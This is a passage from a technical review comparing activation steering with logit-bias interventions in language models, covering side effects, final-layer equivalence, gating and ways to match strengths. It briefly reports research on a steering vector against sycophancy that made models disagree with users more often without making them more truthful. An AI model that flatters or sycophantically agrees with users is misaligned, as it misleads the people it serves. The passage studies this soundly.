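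But the theorem applies regardless of the vector's length, even to a vector a billionth as long, which would have no noticeable effect on the output. Being outside the set of reachable states is therefore not in itself a sign of damage.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares natural hidden states with those altered by several common interventions, including one that adds an average difference much as steering does. The altered states fell measurably outside the natural distribution even when the intervention had the intended effect. The paper calls this divergence harmless if it does not change what later layers compute. In the simplest case, the next weight matrix A maps the added vector v to zero, so that A(h + v) = Ah. The divergence is pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs never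 use. The model may then produce the expected answer through those pathways, or behave differently on untested inputs.

### The activation-manifold account

Even if most steered states are harmless, strong steering makes text worse, as Panickssery and colleagues found with CAA. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that assumes training concentrates each layer's hidden states in a limited region, the activation manifold, and that later layers work reliably only near it. In their account, a small steering vector keeps the state close to this region, while a large one moves it farther away.

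They describe this with a validity factor D between 0 and 1, which stands for how reliably the rest of the network can process the steered state. With α for the steering strength, they model it as

D(α) = ( 1 + (α − α₀)² / L )^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered state returns to the manifold, L sets how far the strength can go beyond α₀ before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own values of α₀, L and p.

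Xu and colleagues use D to predict two quantities. Preference is the log-odds of an answer with the intended trait over a matched answer without it. Utility is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task. With constants a, c, d, u and w fitted to the data, the predictions are

preference = (aα + c) D(α) + d

utility = u D(α) + w

With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If a is 1 and c and d are zero, preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at these strengths. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 would therefore weaken the intended trait and reduce utility.

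Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets, and in most settings the curves captured over 95% of the variation in both utility and preference (an R² above 0.95). The utility curve has eight adjustable constants and the preference curve has nine, which makes a close fit easier to get. A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and predict the results on another. For steering vectors, the predictions of utility had an R² between 0.96 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. Predictions of preference were less reliable, with an R² from −0.14 to 0.99. A negative R² means that the curve did worse than predicting the average.

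Utility declines in a regular way as steering strength increases, but the fits provide little evidence about why. Xu and colleagues inferred the constants from the outputs and never measured how far the hidden states were from the manifold. The curves also had similar shapes when they changed the model's weights, either directly or with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices. Even a logit bias, which changes no hidden state on a given prefix, can produce a rise followed by a fall, as in An and colleagues' tests of SWAI. A curve of this shape therefore doesn't show that hidden states have left the manifold.

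Their measure of utility is also narrow because it is based on the total probability the model gives to the two reference answers, one with the trait and one without. A steered model that preferred a third, equally good answer would score lower even though it had lost no ability.

At least one rival explanation for the loss of quality does not involve a manifold. In the mathematical analysis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), strong steering eventually concentrates the next-token probabilities on a few tokens, and the best strengths favour the intended tokens without reaching that point. A large enough bias on a few logits would also concentrate the probabilities on a few tokens.

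*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the manifold by varying the path of the steering. The experiment used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the hidden states for the seven days lie on a ring, a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle, where no natural state lies. The researchers fitted a curved surface to the natural states and steered along it. This produced outputs closer to the model's natural outputs than steering in a straight line did. The result supports the idea that leaving the natural region matters, but only for simple tasks with an orderly structure.

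Distance from natural states is nevertheless a poor guide to whether the computation has gone wrong. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted artificial pathways in four models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but altered hidden states could switch them on, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions had succeeded by the wrong route. They then checked whether those interventions had moved the hidden state further from its natural neighbours than legitimate successes had. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the wrong-route success was further away in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The best result on any task was 62%.

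In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activity outside its usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% in one test, but that test deliberately excluded the directions the model normally uses. Their detector can also miss abnormal combinations of neuron activity when each neuron is within its normal range. Liu and Chen studied how interventions achieve their intended results, not whether they make text worse, so their findings don't refute Xu and colleagues. But the findings undermine the assumption that a state further from the manifold must be less valid.

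### Entanglement between behaviours

Steering can also have side effects without any breakdown, because behaviours are connected inside the model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these connections for 67 behaviours, such as using analogies, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They built a difference-of-averages vector for each behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

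Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some changes were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain policies more clearly raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points.

Ong and colleagues kept each vector weak enough that the text stayed fluent and perplexity rose by no more than 20%, so the side effects appeared well before the model broke down. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, which means the side effects weren't a response to disturbance in general. Raj, who also measured benchmark losses under CAA, likewise found that the effects depended on the learned directions. If steering caused harm merely by pushing hidden states out of their natural region, random vectors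 should have changed the scores more.

A single axis, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering towards initiative, for instance, also produced more explanation and examples. In the models' ordinary answers, the main axis accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so steering connects behaviours that otherwise vary much more independently. This could affect reasoning too, since a model steered to be brief may leave out intermediate steps that it needs.

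An obvious explanation for entanglement is that the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, so that moving along one also means moving along the other. Developers sometimes check for this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained at most 23%. Similarity can't do much better because it is the same whichever of two behaviors is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

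Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating what later layers do to the vector. Using only unsteered text, they fitted a linear map T from the layer where they add the vector to a layer four or five further on. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

effect = (T v(i)) · r(j)

The largest forecast effects had the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were less accurate at ranking all the side effects of a new vector, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.39. Replacing the map's estimate with the actual change in the hidden state improved the forecasts little, so most of the error came from the probes.

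The map reflects only how the layers treat natural hidden states, yet it predicts nearly as well as the real change does. At moderate strengths, later layers therefore seem to process a steering vector much as they process natural variation. This is more consistent with steering redirecting the computation than corrupting it, although steering often also changes behaviours that nobody wanted to change.

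A language model assigned the scores, and its agreement with a human rater met the researchers' own standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours. The scores measure style and conduct, not knowledge or correct reasoning. Ong and colleagues did not test output-layer methods, which could change behaviours they don't target. For instance, a bias towards simple words may also shorten explanations.

### How much of the charge holds up

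It is well established that steering changes later computation, moves hidden states outside the set that prompts can reach, and alters behaviours that nobody meant to change. A fitted model describes the regular decline in utility at higher steering strengths and often predicts new data well. It is still an assumption that utility declines because later layers can't process states far from the manifold. Testing this would require measuring distance from the manifold and accuracy on unrelated tasks in the same steered runs, and including a logit bias that changes the output by the same amount for comparison. Steering does not always corrupt hidden states, since Shih and colleagues' edited model still applied the next move correctly in most cases.

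## When steering and logit changes are the same operation

How much a steering vector can disturb depends partly on how many layers come after it. A vector that enters at layer 13 of a 32-layer model passes through 19 more layers. A vector u that enters after the last layer passes through none and goes straight to the unembedding matrix W. Leaving out normalisation for now:

W(h + u) = Wh + Wu

Here Wh is the original logits, and Wu is a logit bias, with one number per token. Adding u to the last hidden state and adding Wu to the logits give exactly the same probabilities. No attention block takes the last hidden state as input, so the KV cache is also the same in both cases. Activation steering at this point in the network is therefore an output-layer intervention.

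The reverse is only partly true. In Llama 3.1 8B, u has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so for most biases b there is no u with Wu = b. Biases towards groups of similar tokens are the easiest to produce. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that adding a token's row of W to the last hidden state makes that token more likely. But this also raises the logit of every token whose row points in a similar direction. Suppose each row has two numbers, (1, 0) for "big" and (0.8, 0.6) for "large". Adding u = (1.5, 0) raises the logit of "big" by 1.5 and that of "large" by 1.2. This multiplies the odds of "big" against "large" by e^0.3, or about 1.35, whereas a bias of 1.5 on "big" alone would multiply them by about 4.5.

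In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

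In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector made the model more likely to open with "Step". When the model always picked its most likely token, adding "Step" by hand worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues think this is because the vector acts at every position and so also disturbs later tokens. A constant logit bias has the same weakness because it also acts at every position.

### What the final normalisation changes

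Most models have a normalisation layer between the last hidden state and W. In Llama, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square size s and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, collected in a vector g. If u enters before this layer and s' is the size of h + u, the new logits are

z' = (s / s') z + W(g ⊙ u) / s'

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term is a logit bias, but its size now depends on s' and so on the prefix. The first term rescales all the original logits, as a change of sampling temperature would. Suppose u is as long as h and at right angles to it, so that s' is 1.41 times s. In the baker example, the gap of 1.0 between the logits of "19" and "20" shrinks to 0.71. The probability of "19" falls from 0.73 to 0.67, even if u itself favours neither number.

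*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 that use this effect. They write almost entirely in directions that W maps nearly to zero, so they make the hidden state longer with little direct effect on the logits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that when the activity of one such neuron was increased, the normalisation layer divided by a larger number and the probabilities became more even, while the ranking of tokens stayed mostly the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching off the three strongest of these neurons hardly changed the prediction error in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation layers, which confirms that the neurons work through normalisation.

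Steering just before the normalisation layer still amounts to an output-layer intervention, because software given s and s' could make the same change to the logits, but that change is no longer a constant bias. When u is short compared with h, s' is close to s and the difference is small.

### The cost of a final-layer change

Entesari and colleagues work with vectors that enter after the normalisation layer, so the simple formula applies exactly. They calculate how far a small vector moves the next-token probabilities:

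KL ≈ ½ Var(Wu)

The variance is over all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. The formula depends on the intervention only through the change in the logits, so it applies equally to an ordinary logit bias, with b in place of Wu. If "big" and "large" each have probability 0.5, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.1² × 0.25, or 0.00125, for a bias of 0.1 on "big", which is almost exactly right. For a bias of 1.5, it gives 0.28, but the true divergence is 0.22. If "big" instead starts at 0.01, the formula gives 0.011 for the same bias of 1.5, and the true value is 0.03. The approximation can therefore be too high or too low when the change is large.

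Their method, MISVO, uses this quantity as a penalty. For each prompt, it starts with a zero vector at every token position, samples a batch of answers and scores them. It then moves the vectors towards the better answers while the penalty pulls them back. After 16 or 32 rounds, it returns the best answer it has found. Entesari and colleagues compared it with AISP, another final-layer steering method, and with best-of-N, which samples the same number of answers from the unaltered model and keeps the best. They tested seven combinations of four models and two tasks, and MISVO had the highest average reward in six, including one tie with best-of-N. On programming problems, for instance, the best answers MISVO found with a 1.2-billion-parameter model passed 73.9% of the tests, compared with 70.3% for best-of-N.

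They also measured divergence for this model on 100 open-ended prompts. Summed over an answer, it was 47.5 with the penalty, 162.2 without it and 303.9 for AISP. The version with the penalty also earned the highest reward. Its vectors were 28% shorter than those without the penalty. By the formula, that alone would only halve the divergence, so the rest of the reduction came from better directions.

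A divergence of 47.5 is still large. Answers had at most 512 tokens, so the divergence is at least 0.09 per token, which is far too high to guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. Entesari and colleagues measured it on text from the original model, so by the chain rule for KL divergence it is not the divergence between whole answers. For the open-ended prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, which may make the method look better than it is. They did not test whether steering towards one goal harmed unrelated abilities.

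### Steering at earlier layers as a logit change

The effect of steering at an earlier layer can also be written as a logit change, as long as the prefix is fixed. Run the model on the prefix with and without the vector, and subtract:

b(prefix) = steered logits − original logits

Adding this b to the original logits reproduces the steered prediction exactly, whatever the layers in between did. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering similarly, by comparing the gap between two answers' logits with and without the steering vector. In *EMO*, Xia, Tang and Deng (2026) state the same identity for changes to a model's weights or prompt.

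EMO runs a model under two versions of a system prompt. Both runs receive the same generated text, and at each step EMO turns the difference between their predictions into a logit correction. A developer could do something similar with a steered and an unsteered copy of a model by adding b(prefix) to the unsteered copy's logits at every step. This would count as an output-layer intervention because the unsteered copy would have its normal hidden states for every prefix. But it would produce the same text as steering, including the same mistakes.

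In practice, the families differ because b(prefix), unlike a static bias, varies with the context. A static bias towards "Paris" helps after "The capital of France is" but hurts after "The capital of Japan is". A vector at an early layer could make "Paris" more likely in the first case and "Tokyo" in the second, because later layers combine it with information about the country. Likewise, in the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the same edit led to different answers when the next move differed. DExperts and FUDGE also adapt to the context, but they need a second model.

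The closer a steering vector is to the output, the less its effect can vary from token to token. Sinii and colleagues measured this variation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer after a vector was added, the change it caused pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity to the average change of at least 0.8. In later layers the direction varied more, though the similarity always stayed above 0.3. Even a vector at the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than one at the last layer, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers made the vector skip the last layer.

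### Function vectors and the logit lens

Vectors added at early layers can have effects that are hard to see in the vectors themselves. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors for 12 simple tasks in six models. Each was the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without any. When asked for a country's capital without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 8% of the time. With the vector added at layer 4, accuracy reached 88.0% for the best prompt wording, slightly more than the 84% reached with five worked examples. Averaged over eight wordings, each with its best layer and strength, accuracy was 66.5%.

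Nadaf then looked for the answers inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and W directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. At every layer, the correct capital was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at most 5.6% of cases. Nadaf concludes that the vector instructs the model to carry out a computation rather than pushing it towards particular words.

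The gap between 0.880 and 0.056 makes the case for this look stronger than it is, because the lower figure comes from the unsteered model, which rarely gave the right answer anyway. Steering raised it only to 0.078. That is surprisingly low, because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a model about to write "Paris" should score well. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counted only the capital's first token at the next position.

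Decoding the vectors themselves gives better evidence. Nadaf applied the final normalisation and W directly to vectors that achieved over 90% accuracy, and the top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Across tasks, correct answers made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. That share should have been much higher if the vectors worked by directly raising the answers' logits.

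A static bias might still produce part of the same effect. If the unsteered model already ranks Paris above other capitals after "France", raising the logits of all capitals could make Paris the top prediction. Nadaf did not test this.

### An apparent repair of a logical failure

Steering at a late layer can be closer to a static bias than to a repair of the model's reasoning, even when it looks like a repair. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which seemed unable to recognise contradictions. They gave it a premise and a hypothesis, and asked it to reason briefly and answer "entailment" or "contradiction". The model almost always answered "entailment". This was correct for rules such as "if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice", but the model got all 4,957 contradictions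 wrong, including the claim that Alice, who is married to Bob, is married to herself.

Some of the labels are doubtful. If Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, the dataset treats "Alice is next to Charlie" as a contradiction, although three people at a small round table all sit next to each other. The rules the model did well on don't have this problem.

Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector at layer 13 of 16 from the average difference between the model's hidden states when it got contradictions right and when it got them wrong. They first applied the vector only to the rules that the model failed. Accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and the other rules were unaffected because they received no steering. In this test, the vector appeared to repair the model's logic.

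But the vector could have worked for a simpler reason. The model wrote "contradiction" whenever it got a contradiction right and "entailment" whenever it got one wrong, so the difference between the two sets of hidden states might represent little more than a tendency to write one word rather than the other.

To find out, Yuan and Vlachos developed a cross-rule test that applies the vector to rules with the same two answers that the model already handles well. Correct answers should become wrong if the vector merely favours "contradiction", but not if it improves the logic. Questions on unrelated subjects can't detect this bias, because a preference between "entailment" and "contradiction" has no effect on a trivia answer.

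On 500 entailment questions made of artificial sentences, steering cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times, up from 2 without steering. Steering also cut accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on a selection from MNLI, a dataset of more natural text. The vector for that test was made from the model's failures on MNLI.

Yuan and Vlachos also varied which tokens they steered. Steering only at the final answer corrected all the contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning before it corrected none. The vector therefore changed the answer without improving the reasoning meant to lead to it. Moving the intervention to layer 2 raised accuracy from 63.4% to 78.9% but caused 3,465 side effects, so steering at an early layer does not guarantee a real repair.

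### Steering against a constant logit bias

Yuan and Vlachos then compared steering with a constant logit bias of 3.0 on the answer labels, a size they chose to match the vector's effect on the logits. They tested the bias with and without a gate that switched it on only for the contradiction rules. The table also includes the figure for ungated steering from their tests of different strengths.

| Intervention on Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy with gating | Accuracy without gating |
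|---|---|---|
| Activation steering at layer 13 | 100% | 68.3% |
| Constant logit bias | 100% | 68.3% |

The bias had 5,196 side effects without gating and none with it. The ungated bias's 68.3% accuracy is the share of all 16,384 questions answered correctly (1 − 5,196/16,384), although Yuan and Vlachos call it balanced accuracy, which would give both types of question equal weight. The unaltered model scored 69.6% by the same measure, so the ungated bias hardly changed overall accuracy and mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

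The two methods also scored the same on three other reasoning benchmarks, where neither had a gate: 50% on CLUTRR, 29% on SpartQA and 46% on ProntoQA. The unaltered model scored 50%, 71% and 54%. On each benchmark, the scores with and without intervention add up to 100% because the unaltered model always answered "entailment" and both methods made it always answer "contradiction". When the model sampled tokens randomly instead of always taking the most likely one, the two methods' outputs still agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

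Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If ungated steering got 40.4% of all entailment questions right, as in the cross-rule test, its accuracy on the full set could be at most 58%, not the reported 68.3%. A bigger problem is that its reported accuracy is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, although the text says that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining accuracy on the entailment questions. An appendix describes these scores as results on contradictions, which might explain them, but the 69.6% listed with them for the unaltered model clearly covers both types of question. If 100% is the accuracy on the full set, a weaker vector would have avoided the damage to entailment accuracy.

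Yuan and Vlachos also did not measure how closely the vector matched the difference between the two labels' rows in W. Three layers separate the vector from the output, so the case for treating it as a logit bias rests on how similarly the two behave. The token-position test and the cross-rule test both support that interpretation, at least for this small model and a task with two fixed answers.

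### Gating as an explanation of low side effects

In this comparison, changing the site of the intervention did not affect the scores, but removing the gate changed them a lot. If Yuan and Vlachos had compared gated steering only with an ungated bias, steering would have seemed much safer. Comparing ungated steering only with a gated bias would have favoured the bias just as strongly. Low side effects are therefore evidence for one family over the other only if both use the same gate.

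The gate in this experiment was an oracle, which means it used information a deployed system would not have. It was given the rule each question came from, and in this dataset all questions under one rule have the same answer, so a program with that information could answer the questions without a language model. Yuan and Vlachos therefore treat gated steering as a best case for their analysis, not a method to deploy.

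A real gate has to rely on the prompt or the hidden states, and will sometimes be wrong. In the cross-rule test, steering every entailment question lowered accuracy by 59 points. A gate that wrongly switched steering on for 10% of these questions would therefore lower accuracy by about 6 points, and the model would still answer incorrectly on any contradictions the gate missed.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a gate that uses a simple classifier instead of an oracle. The classifier is trained on hidden states to recognise a trait such as compassion. It provides the steering direction, and its decision boundary determines which tokens need steering. For compassion, the direction was almost identical to the one from CAA, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the method's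 main addition to CAA is the gate. The same classifier could switch a logit bias on and off, since reading a hidden state doesn't change it. A developer without access to the hidden states would need a gate that works from the text alone.

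## Comparing interventions at equal strength

An intervention can look harmless because it does very little. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods for making Llama 3.1 8B reason more briefly about maths problems. The model solved 50.6% of the problems without steering, 30.6% with CAA, and 49.0% with PCA, which steers along the direction in which the recorded hidden states vary most. But PCA shortened the reasoning by only 3.0%, compared with 19.3% for CAA. With ITI, the model solved 51.8% of the problems, and its reasoning became slightly longer. We can't tell from these figures how PCA or ITI would affect accuracy at a strength that had the intended effect.

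Asking for brevity in the prompt shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. Strength can't explain this advantage over CAA, because the prompt shortened the reasoning more and reduced accuracy less. Most comparisons are less clear-cut. Comparing a logit bias with a steering vector is even harder, because a bias of 1.5 and a coefficient of 1 share no unit. A fair comparison therefore needs a rule for setting the two strengths.

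### Three matching rules

At least three rules are reasonable:

- Equal effect: set the strengths so that both methods change the target behaviour by the same amount, then compare their side effects.
- Equal KL divergence: set the strengths so that both methods change the next-token probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount, then compare their effects on the target.
- Fixed capability loss: for each method, find the setting with the largest effect that lowers a capability score by no more than a chosen amount, then compare those effects.

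The table shows invented results for a logit bias and a steering vector at three strengths each. Effect and capability loss are in percentage points.

| Intervention | Effect on target | KL on unrelated text | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, weak | 10 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Logit bias, medium | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Logit bias, strong | 30 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Steering vector, weak | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
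| Steering vector, medium | 20 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Steering vector, strong | 30 | 0.10 | 4 |

Whether the bias or the vector does better depends on which quantity a researcher holds equal, and at what level. At an equal effect of 20 points, the bias does better because it reduces capability by 1 point instead of 2. At an equal divergence of 0.10, the vector does better because its effect is 30 points instead of 20, although it also reduces capability more. If the permitted capability loss is 1 point, the bias has an effect of 20 points and the vector 10, but if it is 4 points, the vector has an effect of 30 points and the bias 20.

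Comparing the two methods at equal effect is often closest to what a developer needs, but this is only possible if both can reach the chosen effect. Yuan and Vlachos made a version of this comparison when they matched a constant logit bias to their steering vector.

One way to compare interventions at equal strength is to match their KL divergence from the unmodified model on unrelated text. This needs no capability test, but the result depends on which text is used. It also fails for gated interventions, because an intervention that stays off on unrelated text has zero divergence there at any strength.

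Cai and colleagues define the fixed-loss rule as choosing the intervention a that maximises the gain G(a) while keeping the utility loss L(a) at or below ρ. The chosen intervention depends on ρ and on which abilities L covers. Researchers should also choose the strength using different questions from those in the final comparison. Otherwise, a method with many possible settings has more chances to get a lucky score.

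Plotting side effects against the intended effect at many strengths avoids having to choose a single level at which to compare interventions. An and colleagues tested SWAI at several bias sizes but didn't measure unrelated abilities, so their results could supply only the intended effect for such a plot, not the side effects.

### Curves for 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves using an evaluation suite called SteerScope. The paper tests 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most of the steering methods had 14 strength settings, while prompting had only one.

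The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Most of the methods learned each of the 500 concepts from 72 pairs of answers written by a language model, with the concept in one answer of each pair and not the other. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer the methods produced from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is this concept score, and three others measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining 11 measure side effects:

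- relevance to the instruction, fluency and compliance with precise formatting instructions
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, easy maths problems and truthfulness
- two measures of social bias, harmful answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones

Yang and colleagues combined the 11 metrics by dividing each one's decline by its possible range and averaging the results. A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.6 on the two-point scale counts as 0.2, as does a fall of 20 percentage points on MMLU.

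No steering method at any strength had both a higher concept score and a lower composite side effect than prompting, on either model. A language model had written the prompt for each concept. The composite side effect generally rose as a method's strength and concept score increased. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

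This does not make prompting better than steering in every respect. The table shows results from a separate test on English prompts, with each method tested at one strength. All figures are changes on the two-point scales, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
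| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the model-written prompt but had larger side effects. At about the same effect, A-PSR kept much more relevance than the fixed prompt but was less fluent. The difference of averages, the method behind CAA, did worse than the model-written prompt on all three measures. AUSteer, which steers selected components inside the layers, had the smallest side effects of the steering methods, but it also had no effect on the target.

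An average of 11 metrics depends on how they are weighted, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, nothing beat the model-written prompt on both measures. When they drew weightings concentrated on a few metrics, this still held in 89% of them for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The task may exaggerate some side effects. The training answers had to include the concept even if they made less sense as a result, so a method that learned from them faithfully would produce less relevant answers. The side effects also varied with the language of the prompt. On the smaller model, the difference of averages changed the concept score by almost the same amount in other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Two methods matched on English text may therefore no longer match on Korean text.

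Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it did not target. On the smaller model, some vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect of a general disturbance to the hidden states should not depend on the vector's sign, so this result fits Ong and colleagues' finding that behaviours are entangled.

Yang and colleagues did not test any output-layer intervention, so we can't use SteerScope to rank the two families. Prompting is not a substitute for one, because a prompt changes the hidden states of all later tokens. The prompt still had few side effects, which suggests that changing hidden states is not harmful in itself and that how they change matters more.

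### Equal divergence as a test of what a vector does

Matching by KL divergence can also help to establish whether a steering vector works because of the concept it is named after. The usual check compares it with random vectors of the same length. But the same length can have very different effects on the output in different directions, as Entesari and colleagues' formula for the last layer showed. For a small vector v with coefficient c at any layer, the divergence is approximately

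KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore chose c separately for each vector, so that the divergence on unrelated prompts was always between 0.09 and 0.11. They set c without looking at the vector's effect on the target behaviour.

One experiment compared a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 control vectors, 320 from each of three families. The first family pointed in random directions. The second pointed in random directions within the eight main directions in which the model's hidden states vary. The third consisted of CAA vectors rebuilt after randomly swapping the two answers within training pairs, which should remove the concept and keep everything else.

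The CAA vector raised the target score, a difference between the logits of two answers, by 4.23 on average. At the same divergence, random directions raised it by 1.12, about a quarter as much. No vector in the first two families raised the score as much as the CAA vector did, but four in the third family raised it more. On the statistical test that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance, the CAA vector beat the first two families but narrowly failed to beat the third.

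That failure is hard to interpret because swapping the answers did not fully remove the concept. About a quarter of the vectors in the third family still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the CAA vector, and the four that exceeded it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. A comparison with near-copies can't show that the concept is irrelevant. Reversing the CAA vector lowered the score by 3.90, so its direction clearly mattered. But vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, which means many rather different vectors would have worked nearly as well.

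A stricter test used the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions to detect vectors that help on average but do harm in some cases. That effect was −1.50 for the CAA vector, which failed the test against all three families. Luo and colleagues don't know how often the test would miss a real effect, so they don't treat the failure as proof that the vector is unspecific. Vectors for switching from English to French passed all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while vectors for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

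The results also depended on the measure. On new factual questions, the sycophancy vector did not reliably improve accuracy in any of three models, although it still improved the logit difference in Qwen. Another test included users who were right and users who were wrong. In three of four combinations of model and measure, the vector improved answers to users who were wrong but worsened answers to users who were right. The vector may therefore have made the models more likely to disagree with users without making them more truthful.

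Equal divergence makes vectors comparable in one respect, but it does not establish what caused the effect. Luo and colleagues tested only steering vectors, but the same search could set the size of a logit bias. A comparison of steering vectors with logit biases should include random versions of both, since some of the effect may come from any change of that size.

### The closest distribution for a given reward

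The strongest theoretical argument for output-layer interventions starts from a trade-off between reward and divergence. With Q(y) and P(y) again for the original and altered models' probabilities of an answer y, let R(y) be a reward, such as a score for simple language. Entesari and colleagues take as the ideal the distribution P that maximises

J(P) = average reward under P − λ KL(P‖Q)

where λ sets how much divergence costs. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

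P*(y) = Q(y) exp( R(y)/λ ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives this result with a Lagrange multiplier, but substituting P* into the objective gives a shorter proof:

J(P) = λ ln Z − λ KL(P‖P*)

The first term does not depend on P, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when P equals P*, so P* maximizes J. No other distribution with the same average reward is closer to the original, because it would have a higher J than P*.

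P* also preserves the relative odds of any two answers with the same reward, which matters for reasoning. Suppose the reward measures only how simple the language is, and a correct and an incorrect solution are equally simple. If the correct solution is nine times as likely as the incorrect one under the original model, it is also nine times as likely under P*.

An output-layer intervention can produce P* exactly, one token at a time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the necessary result: the new probability of a prefix is proportional to its original probability times the average of exp(R/λ) over the ways the original model might continue. The bias for a candidate token v is therefore

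b(v) = ln( average of exp( R(y)/λ ) over the original model's continuations of prefix + v )

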